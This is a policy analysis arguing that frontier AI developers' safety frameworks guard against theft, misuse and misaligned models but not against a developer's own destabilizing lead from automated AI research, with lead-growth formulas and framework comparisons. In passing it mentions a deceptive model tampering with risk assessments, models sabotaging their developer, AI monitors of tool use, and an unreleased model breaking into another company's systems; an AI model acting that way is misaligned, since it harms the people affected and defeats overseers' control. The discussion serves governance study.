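# Why security and alignment safeguards do not address an AI developer's own destabilizing lead

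## The argument and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, in which they list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions they plan to take once a model has them. One of these abilities is AI research. Developers say it calls for caution partly because a company whose AI systems design better AI systems might advance so fast that it upsets the balance of power between countries or leaves lawmakers no time to respond. But the precautions they attach to this ability are mostly meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the model, or to stop the model from working against its developer, and a developer could succeed at all of this and still end up dangerously far ahead.

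### Terms

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safety training. *Weight security* covers the measures that stop outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying or altering the weights.

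*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues the goals its developer intended and does not secretly work against them. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how to make alignment work serve the public, also defines alignment in terms of the developer's intentions. Neither definition requires those intentions to be good. *Insider controls* stop individual staff, including executives, from using a model in ways that break rules the company itself writes.

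A *safety framework* links dangerous capabilities to precautions, largely through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. If testing shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, called the *capability threshold*, the company adds certain protections. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the three that already existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At their thresholds, all three companies planned to secure the model's weights and limit the harm that users could do with it. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though many of the measures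 are voluntary.

*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of building better AI systems. This report measures the speed-up in *baseline months*. A baseline month is the AI progress made in one month at the pace before AI sped up research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses much the same measure, describing a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, if better algorithms and more computing power together make training 9 times as effective in an ordinary year, they make it about 81 times as effective in a year at double pace, because the gains multiply. A company working at that pace makes 24 baseline months of progress in 12 calendar months.

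A *capability lead* is how far one developer's best AI systems are ahead of its nearest rival's, in calendar time or in capability. The two measures diverge once research speeds up. A gap equal to 12 months of progress at the old pace takes a rival only six months to close at double the pace. A *destabilizing lead* is one large enough to provoke rivals, concentrate power or outpace the institutions meant to govern AI. The definition gives no number, and probably could not, because a few months' lead that may trouble nobody in translation might trouble every defence ministry in cyberattack. The *internal-external gap* is the difference between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one outsiders can use.

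### The argument in four steps

1. Developers' frameworks give a destabilizing shift in power or pace as one reason to fear automated AI research.
2. The safeguards that developers attach to that threshold stop theft, misuse and misaligned models.
3. A developer can succeed at all of these and still hold a destabilizing lead.
4. So that reason for precaution has no matching safeguard.

The first two steps concern what developers have written, so readers can check them against the documents. Anthropic lists "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" among its worries, and recommends that developers show that outsiders, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe. On the pace of progress, METR wrote in 2024 that automated research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee them.

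The mismatch may have arisen from the way people in the field usually model risk. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm of each kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm that a success does. A formula like this practically hands the developer its list of safeguards. Keep the weights away from attackers and $N$ falls; train the model to refuse and $P$ falls. For automated AI research the same researchers put the formula aside. They write that it has no single path to harm and could instead worsen other risks, the concentration of power among them, so they propose to track the rate of progress. A capability lead has no attempts to count and no attacker to keep out. The developer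 is using its own product for its own work.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism that the frameworks, like laws that use computing power as a threshold, regulate what developers must do as capability rises but specify very little about who may obtain that capability. The paper is about downstream customers, but a developer's lead raises the same question about competitors, governments and the public.

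A reader could accept all of this and still dispute the fourth step by arguing that a company's framework was never the right place to deal with the company's own power. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and a legislature or competition authority might do this job better. If other institutions can handle the lead, then the missing safeguard is not a flaw in the framework. But in that case a developer cannot cite its framework as a reason for others not to worry about its lead, and someone has to check that those institutions are actually handling it.

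### An imaginary developer

The third step requires only one case in which all the safeguards work and the lead still grows. In a hypothetical example, a company is three baseline months ahead of its nearest rival. Nobody steals its weights. Its models do exactly what it intends and have no hidden aims, its customers never manage to misuse them, and its staff, including the chief executive, follow company rules.

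Then the company's AI systems begin to speed up its research. For a year it works at twice the old pace while the rival stays at the old one, so it makes 24 baseline months of progress to the rival's 12, and its lead grows from 3 baseline months to 15. Suppose also that the company, which used to release each model as soon as it was ready, now keeps each one internal for six months. At the end of the year, its customers are using the model it finished in the middle of the year, which is 3 baseline months ahead of the rival's best. To outsiders, the race looks as close as it did at the start, although the real lead is five times as large.

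The arithmetic overstates the lead, because a real rival would also speed up by using AI in its research. That would shrink the lead, perhaps to nothing. But the safeguards would not have caused the change, and they would look equally successful whether or not the lead shrank.

A rival state cannot inspect this company's model weights, so it does not know whether the lead is 3 baseline months or 15, and a cautious defence planner will assume the larger figure. The models' alignment does not reassure the rival either, because a model that does whatever its developer intends will help to design weapons or break into foreign networks if the developer, or the government with power over the developer, intends that. The rival may see a model that obeys its owner perfectly as more dangerous than an unreliable one.

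A regulator in the company's own country has less reason to fear attack and more reason to fear acting too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a datacenter. The imaginary developer makes this problem worse in two ways. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of ordinary progress, and the officials who drafted it would have been looking at a public model 12 baseline months behind the one inside the company.

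Even if models and staff all follow company rules to the letter, citizens have reason to worry about who writes those rules, because whoever does controls everything the lead makes possible. Karpf (2026) raises this concern about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he objects less to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development than to entrusting Amodei with so much power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as leaving its founders largely in charge indefinitely, through a special class of share. Citizens can think well of these founders and still want a say in those decisions. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. In the imaginary case, the builders' choices have come to matter much more and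 society's much less, although no one has broken a rule.

The doubled pace in this story is no longer far-fetched. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what current models had shown. Days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. These numbers compare Anthropic with its own past and do not show how far ahead it is of its rivals,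 which may have sped up too.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who accept the argument may be making either of two claims. The *weak claim* is that the safeguards do not affect the lead, since a developer can satisfy all of them whether it is one month ahead or thirty. The *strong claim* is that the safeguards make the lead grow larger or last longer than it would have without them. Reading the frameworks can largely settle the weak claim but not the strong one, which is about cause and effect.

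The weak claim would fail if some framework contained a safeguard that a developer could not satisfy while holding a destabilizing lead. The closest candidate is an Anthropic commitment that ties a precaution to being ahead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. But the argument it must make follows its recommendations about outsiders, insiders and misaligned models, and the imaginary developer could make that argument on the first day and never delay. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk does include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", though, and if the company ever held back a model because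 its own lead threatened such destabilization, the weak claim would be false of Anthropic.

The argument could also fail if security and alignment work used up so much staff time and computing power that leaders regularly lost the months they had gained. The safeguards would then limit leads even though nobody designed them to. Amodei (2026) does not seem to be counting on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that investing in risk prevention is not enough and that developers must also slow the improvement of their models. This supports the argument only in part, because he wants the extra time so that prevention can keep up, and the imaginary developer's prevention has already succeeded.

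The strong claim rests on two mechanisms. Weight security closes one route by which a rival might catch up, and alignment speeds up the leader by letting it hand more of its research to its models without fear of sabotage. The general idea that safety work can backfire has come up before. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes four problems that might make alignment efforts increase large-scale risk, and suggests remedies for each. Evidence that the two mechanisms are weak would count against the strong claim. For example, rivals might catch up just as quickly without stealing anything, by hiring the leader's staff or training on its public models' answers. Developers might hand over as much research to models they distrust as to models they trust. The precautions might also slow the leader more than its rivals.

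At least one case does offer some support for the strong claim. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy plausibly protects a lead and also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast the company is moving. But the evidence is thin, because Anthropic was withholding research information, not model weights, and outsiders cannot tell how much a competitor would have gained from it. Publication might also have sped up the whole field, which would have given a regulator even less time.

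Someone can accept the strong claim and still want to keep the safeguards. The claim is about the size of one developer's lead with and without them, and a smaller lead is not always safer. A theft that cuts the lead from 15 baseline months to nothing does so by giving the thief the model, and the thief may be the rival with the fewest scruples about using it.

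## What developers' frameworks warn of and what they require

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all set thresholds for automated AI research, so readers can check the first two steps of the argument against their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. In September, OpenAI was still rating new models against the 2025 version.

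### Where each developer draws the line

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset "the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it tests only for AI research, which suits current models and is easier to measure than the other fields. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other threats very quickly.

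Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected AI capabilities improving at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it has ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress would speed up further if the trend continued.

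The doubling test works on a multiplying scale. If $S$ is the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms in an ordinary year, a company working at $k$ times the ordinary pace achieves a yearly gain of

$$G = S^{k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad k = \frac{\log G}{\log S}$$

In Anthropic's example, where $S$ is 9, a gain of 81 gives $k = 2$ and meets the test, but a gain of 27, three times the ordinary figure, gives only $k = 1.5$. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

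Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to pin down. The July revision covers cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If the overall pace stays level, the threshold is not met, however much AI contributes. That suits a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but makes it a poor measure of a lead. Suppose a shortage of computing power halves the pace of research across the industry, and one company's AI systems double its pace, returning it to the baseline. In a year, that company makes 12 baseline months of progress while a rival without such systems makes six. The company has gained six baseline months on its rival and is still well short of its threshold.

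Google has two thresholds, an acceleration level and an automation level. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. To judge whether a model is near either level, Google may look at how fast its own research is going. It does not rely on this for other dangers, because outsiders may work harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, but it expects nobody to try much harder than Google to use a model for AI research.

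OpenAI calls its category AI self-improvement and divides it into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means that AI research is fully automated. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to its successor, o3, would take four weeks.

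A fivefold speed-up is a high threshold for catching a growing lead. A developer working at four times the 2024 pace would make 48 months of progress, measured at that 2024 pace, in a year. If its rival stayed at the 2024 pace, the developer's lead would grow by 36 months of progress without meeting the fivefold threshold. OpenAI would have to rely on the other sign, the superhuman research agent, to notice the problem.

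OpenAI's routine tests measure what a model can do and do not measure the company's own pace. One test uses 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.05%, below the level that OpenAI would treat as a sign of High capability. In another test, Astra beat its predecessor at making a small language model train faster, but OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra could design and run training at the largest scale.

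All these thresholds measure a developer against its own past or its own staff, so its lead over rivals does not affect where it stands on any of them.

### The reasons they give

Developers fear automated research partly because it could cause a destabilizing shift in power or pace. Anthropic comes closest to saying this, since it defines the threshold by fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. That progress is enough to do the harm, whoever makes it. Anthropic was already concerned about pace in October 2024, when it first added a threshold for AI research and warned that rapid and unpredictable advances might outrun its ability to evaluate and address new risks. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that AI systems that design their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

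The phrase about the balance of power could be read as a warning about theft, in which a hostile state steals the model, speeds up its weapons research and overtakes its neighbours, but the wording does not single out that case. Anthropic has also played down theft in this area before. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard at the time did not need to stop the most sophisticated insiders. It explained that, for the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the dangers generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on stolen weights. This explanation counts against the theft reading, but it concerns misalignment and does not address the company's own power.

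Google gives a reason about pace, writing that models good at AI research might, if poorly managed, reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. It also says that such models could worsen misalignment, misuse and "structural risks". People who work on AI risk usually use "structural risks" to mean harms that come from the way a technology changes incentives and the balance between groups, without anyone misusing it or any system going wrong. A destabilizing lead is a good example. But Google describes its safeguards as ways to prevent theft and to counter misuse and misalignment, and includes none for the structural risks it warns of.

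Google's explanation of its security levels focuses on a *threat actor*, someone who obtains the model and intends harm. At the acceleration level, Google worries that such a person could go on to build more powerful models, and that a theft could damage society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. At the automation level, anyone with unrestricted access and enough computing power might soon reach abilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds. Google itself has unrestricted access to its models and an enormous amount of computing power. It leaves itself out because it understandably does not regard itself as a threat, but a foreign defence ministry would have no reason to make the same exception.

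OpenAI's reasons for tracking self-improvement are narrower still. It warns that a major acceleration could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight practices can handle, and that people could lose control of the AI system. It says it gives self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and might have severe effects that are hard to predict. This warning about pace mainly concerns OpenAI's own oversight, and the self-improvement category contains no warning about the balance of power.

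OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track help explain the omission. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company could gain a dangerous amount of power without causing any deaths or measurable economic loss. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion, a diffuse danger, from the framework, writing that it did not meet the criteria and that many of its problems need solutions at the level of society. OpenAI could reasonably say the same of a capability lead.

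The first step therefore holds for all three companies only because it is worded as power *or* pace. All three warn about pace, but only Anthropic warns plainly about power. Google does so at most through the words "structural risks". The result is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which is the most exposed to the charge of leaving the danger unaddressed because it described the danger most openly.

### What the developers ask of themselves

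Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It then split its policy into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, explaining that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says it expects the recommendations to guide its work but cannot commit to following them if other companies do not.

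At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make three strong arguments:

1. No user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing its weights.
2. Malicious employees with the highest level of access do not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe either.
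3. The models have no dangerous goals from training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Under the first argument, developers would probably need security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting weights. They should prepare for the strongest attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, which would relax security between rivals. Nobody has yet created such a regime.

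For the second, Anthropic expects that companies will need insider controls that bind even the chief executive. The third calls for very high standards of evidence. By the time a company crosses this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and a deceptive model could tamper with the results.

Anthropic's plans for itself are similar. It will fund unconventional security research, which it calls "moonshot" projects, and keep logs of all critical AI development. AI systems will search those logs for security threats, for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and for training that departs from the public constitution describing how its models should behave. Anthropic also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to have an internal team that finds more ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. At least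 one outside party would review the published results. The logs would be very useful to a regulator trying to measure how fast the company is moving, but Anthropic does not plan to use them for that.

Google recommends RAND's security level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for automation. It stops at level 3 for acceleration partly because stronger security slows innovation, and partly because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. If Google is right, much of a company's lead is hard to steal, and the company would keep that part even after a theft.

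Google also has measures against misuse and misalignment, including limits on what a model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training. It requires them before it releases a model and before what it calls high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. They may still apply when a model is used to speed up research, because Google's own staff have to put it to work, and Google could well treat that as high-risk internal deployment. The only safeguard that applies to further training is security against theft and tampering. Even there, Google allows itself to accept less than the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what rivals apply to similar models.

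OpenAI requires less at the lower threshold, where the only specific requirement for a model rated High in self-improvement is security controls. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats the High rating in self-improvement mostly as an early signal that it should already have made major progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

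### OpenAI's duty to halt

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This goes further than anything Google requires, and of the three frameworks' provisions it looks most like a limit on the pace of development. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical models must withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside the company. The imaginary developer, whose models are secure and aligned, could show that its approach meets this requirement and resume at once, so the halt need not limit its lead.

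OpenAI has not disclosed having to apply the rule to self-improvement, but it has faced the same rule in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

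According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met new security standards. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also required AI monitors to watch Astra whenever it used tools, and estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

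OpenAI formally rated the model Critical on September 1, as its *Path to Astra* announced. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first finding. OpenAI did slow down, and it says this greatly set back its research. But it justified the slowdown by the need to monitor, align and contain its models, and resumed work as it met those needs. A halt for self-improvement would probably go the same way and might reduce the developer's lead by a few weeks.

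The post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that OpenAI has never defined the Critical standard, and that outside organisations test its models for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. It proposes that independent evaluators decide when a model has reached the threshold, and suggests a halt once models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months. This would make the halt harder to evade, but it would still depend on one company's abilities and not on the gap between companies. Because the standard is undefined, OpenAI could also add a condition about its lead.

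OpenAI's framework mentions rivals in one place. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, says so publicly, and remains more protective than the other company. Google says it might lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection. Both clauses give a company less excuse for weak safeguards when it is ahead, and Anthropic's clause on being in the lead has a similar effect. But all three call for more of the same kinds of protection from the leader, not for a smaller lead.

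### Harms and safeguards compared

The table matches five harms with what each company requires, plans or recommends for automated AI research. "Empty" means the company has no safeguard directed at that harm.

| Harm | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Defences against state-backed thieves recommended; research into stronger ones planned | Level 3, then level 4, or another level it judges adequate | Security controls from High upwards |
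| Misuse by customers or staff | Limits on use, monitoring, internal rules that bind the chief executive | Measures against large-scale misuse before release | No specific duty at High; undefined safeguards at Critical |
| A misaligned model corrupts its successor | Alignment tests, restricted access, logs of critical development | Monitoring, audits and alignment training before release or high-risk internal use | No specific duty at High; undefined safeguards at Critical |
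| Progress outruns institutions | No limit on pace; regular risk reports, and a delay if clearly ahead with risk not contained | **Empty** | Halt at Critical, until safeguards are specified |
| Power shifts to the developer or its government | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty**, and no warning of this harm |

Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. These documents give outsiders some information about models they cannot use. But the regular reports become less adequate as research speeds up. If research moves twice as fast, the three to six months between reports will contain six to twelve months of progress at the old pace.

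Google has a similar but weaker provision. If a model crosses one of Google's critical thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the authorities. A company that had dealt with theft, misuse and misalignment would probably regard the risk as mitigated, so this clause would give it no reason to tell anyone that its research had doubled in speed. The table therefore leaves Google's cell empty.

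Anthropic must sometimes report how its current and future models compare with its competitors', but this does not fill its cell in the row on power, because the report does not assess whether Anthropic's lead has itself become a danger. The requirement applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that it adds relatively little to that risk. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report. The comparison would include an estimate of the lead, but its purpose is to help the company decide whether it may proceed. A company far enough ahead could also hardly argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

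OpenAI's plans for its next framework do not so far suggest that it will fill the last row. In August the company said it would build the new version around monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes much the same protections for each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and measures against misuse and misalignment after release.

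### California's law and the EU code

A law could in principle supply what the voluntary frameworks lack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

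A lead that grows over a year is not a single incident. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the risk would not count if the government lawfully used a company's models to gain an overwhelming advantage over another country. SB 53 helps a little with pace, because large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may learn from these summaries about dangers in models the public has not seen, but developers don't have to include how quickly they are improving those models or how far behind their rivals are.

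Anthropic deals with legal definitions, such as SB 53's, in compliance documents separate from its own policy. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk includes the destabilization of global systems, so Anthropic voluntarily warns of more than the law requires. If it dropped the phrase about the balance of power, California would have no obvious ground to object under SB 53's definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. Automated research falls under loss of control insofar as a model might improve itself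 beyond human control, but a shift of power towards a company that fully controls its models does not. The code also requires signatories to look for other risks to society as a whole, so European officials could ask about a developer's lead. Until they do, the code provides no safeguard against such a shift of power. Both texts contribute more to the safeguards in the first three rows of the table than to the one missing from the last.

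### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

In an earlier version of the share-sale documents, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. In the filing of November 10, 2026, it wrote that it had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was not about any single model.

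METR, an outside evaluator, had already suggested an earlier date. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before the company announced it. Anthropic itself decides when it has met the threshold. At double the old pace of progress, a delay that long would cover what used to take nearly eight months.

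Even after the announcement, the policy only recommends the three arguments, but it requires Anthropic's next risk report to discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold and, as relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standards. The policy also requires outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the company's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold.

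This wording leaves a gap. On a strict reading, a company that bases its finding on future models, as Anthropic did, can meet the threshold before it has any highly capable model for an outsider to review. Anthropic's clause on being in the lead avoids this gap because it also covers models the company is about to develop.

Where the review applies, reviewers see the report with only legally necessary omissions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise the report's reasoning and Anthropic's choices about what to keep from the public, but they cannot make the company slow down. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release next. They need the approval of the board and the trust only when comparisons with other developers' risks play a major role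 in the decision.

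## How automated research widens a lead

When a developer speeds up its research, the effect on its lead depends on how its rivals respond and on whether the lead is measured in months or in capability.

### The gap formula

Suppose that a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, $L$ months later. Whatever the leader's best system can do today, the follower's will do in $L$ months, and when AI speeds up the leader's research, it speeds up the follower's research just as much $L$ months later. If $v(t)$ is the leader's pace, in baseline months of progress per calendar month, the capability gap is

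$$G(t) = \int_{t-L}^{t} v(s)\,ds = \bar{v} \times L$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the leader's average pace over the last $L$ months. The gap is everything the leader has achieved since it stood where the follower stands now.

A four-month lead is therefore worth 4 baseline months of progress at normal speed, 8 at double speed and 40 at tenfold speed. In each case the follower needs four months to reach what the leader has today, but at higher speeds it faces a much stronger opponent during the wait.

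When a follower is four months behind, the gap takes time to widen. If the leader doubles its pace overnight, the gap is 6 baseline months after two months and reaches 8 after four. If the leader's pace has been doubling every six months and has just reached tenfold, the gap is about 32 baseline months rather than 40, because the leader's average pace over the last four months was less than tenfold. Once the leader returns to normal speed, the follower is still repeating the leader's faster progress, so the gap shrinks to 4 within four months. A burst of automated research therefore gives only a temporary advantage, unless the leader uses it to gain something lasting.

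The imaginary developer's lead grew faster than this because its rival stayed at the old pace. For each of the two kinds of follower, the table shows the gap after a year, in baseline months, starting from a four-month lead.

| Leader's pace | Follower retraces the leader's path | Follower stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 |
| Double | 8 | 16 |
| Tenfold | 40 | 112 |

When the follower stays at the old pace, the lead in calendar time also grows. After a year at double speed, the leader would have passed the follower's current position eight months earlier, and the follower would need another 16 months to reach the leader's position.

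### Compute, copying and diminishing returns

Real followers do not retrace the leader's path exactly, and one reason is that developers have different amounts of computing power, or compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

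Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability out of the same hardware. Research compute runs the experiments that test new ideas, while training compute produces the finished models. In this model, a leader with twice its rival's research compute and the same labour improves its software about 37% faster. If software were the only source of progress, the leader would make as much progress in a year as its rival makes in about 16 months.

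Automation makes this advantage larger because automated researchers need compute too. A leader with twice the compute can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments, which doubles its software progress. Doubling the number of human researchers is harder.

A lead can also help pay for more compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. He argued that developers can use this revenue to buy the compute for further growth. AI revenue is an imperfect guide to who can afford the most compute, since Google can pay for its AI research out of its other businesses.

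Copying works in the follower's favour. Followers can learn from the leader's papers, former staff and public models, or steal from it. If a follower does its own research at pace $v_F$ and also closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining gap each month by copying, the gap stops growing when

$$G = \frac{v_L - v_F}{c}$$

where $v_L$ is the leader's pace. Suppose the follower works at the old pace and copies away a tenth of the gap every month. Against a leader at double speed, it ends up 10 baseline months behind, and against a leader at tenfold speed, 90. So copying stops the gap from growing for ever but may still leave it very large. The fraction also depends partly on the leader, which can publish less or keep its best models internal.

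Diminishing returns also help the follower. The leader has to find new ideas, and these become harder to find as it uses up the easy ones. A follower with the same resources is still working through the easier ideas, often knowing which of them worked, so it should narrow the gap.

A shortage of compute for experiments limits how fast the leader can go. In Greenblatt's model, ten times the labour with the same research compute makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast, so a four-month lead in software would be worth about 14 baseline months rather than 40. There might also be a maximum speed that no amount of labour could exceed. If it were five times the normal pace, a four-month lead could never be worth more than 20 baseline months. Every developer would face such a limit, but it would be higher for one with more compute.

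### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the leader's actual pace. For Anthropic, the best public evidence is METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

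According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's staff worked from records and interviews, and neither tried the unreleased models themselves nor asked for access to them.

The doubled pace that METR reported is for well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result, and is relative to the baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the team supported that figure, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. For a developer four months ahead of a follower on the same path, that range makes the lead equal to about 5 to 12 months of progress at the baseline pace.

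Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

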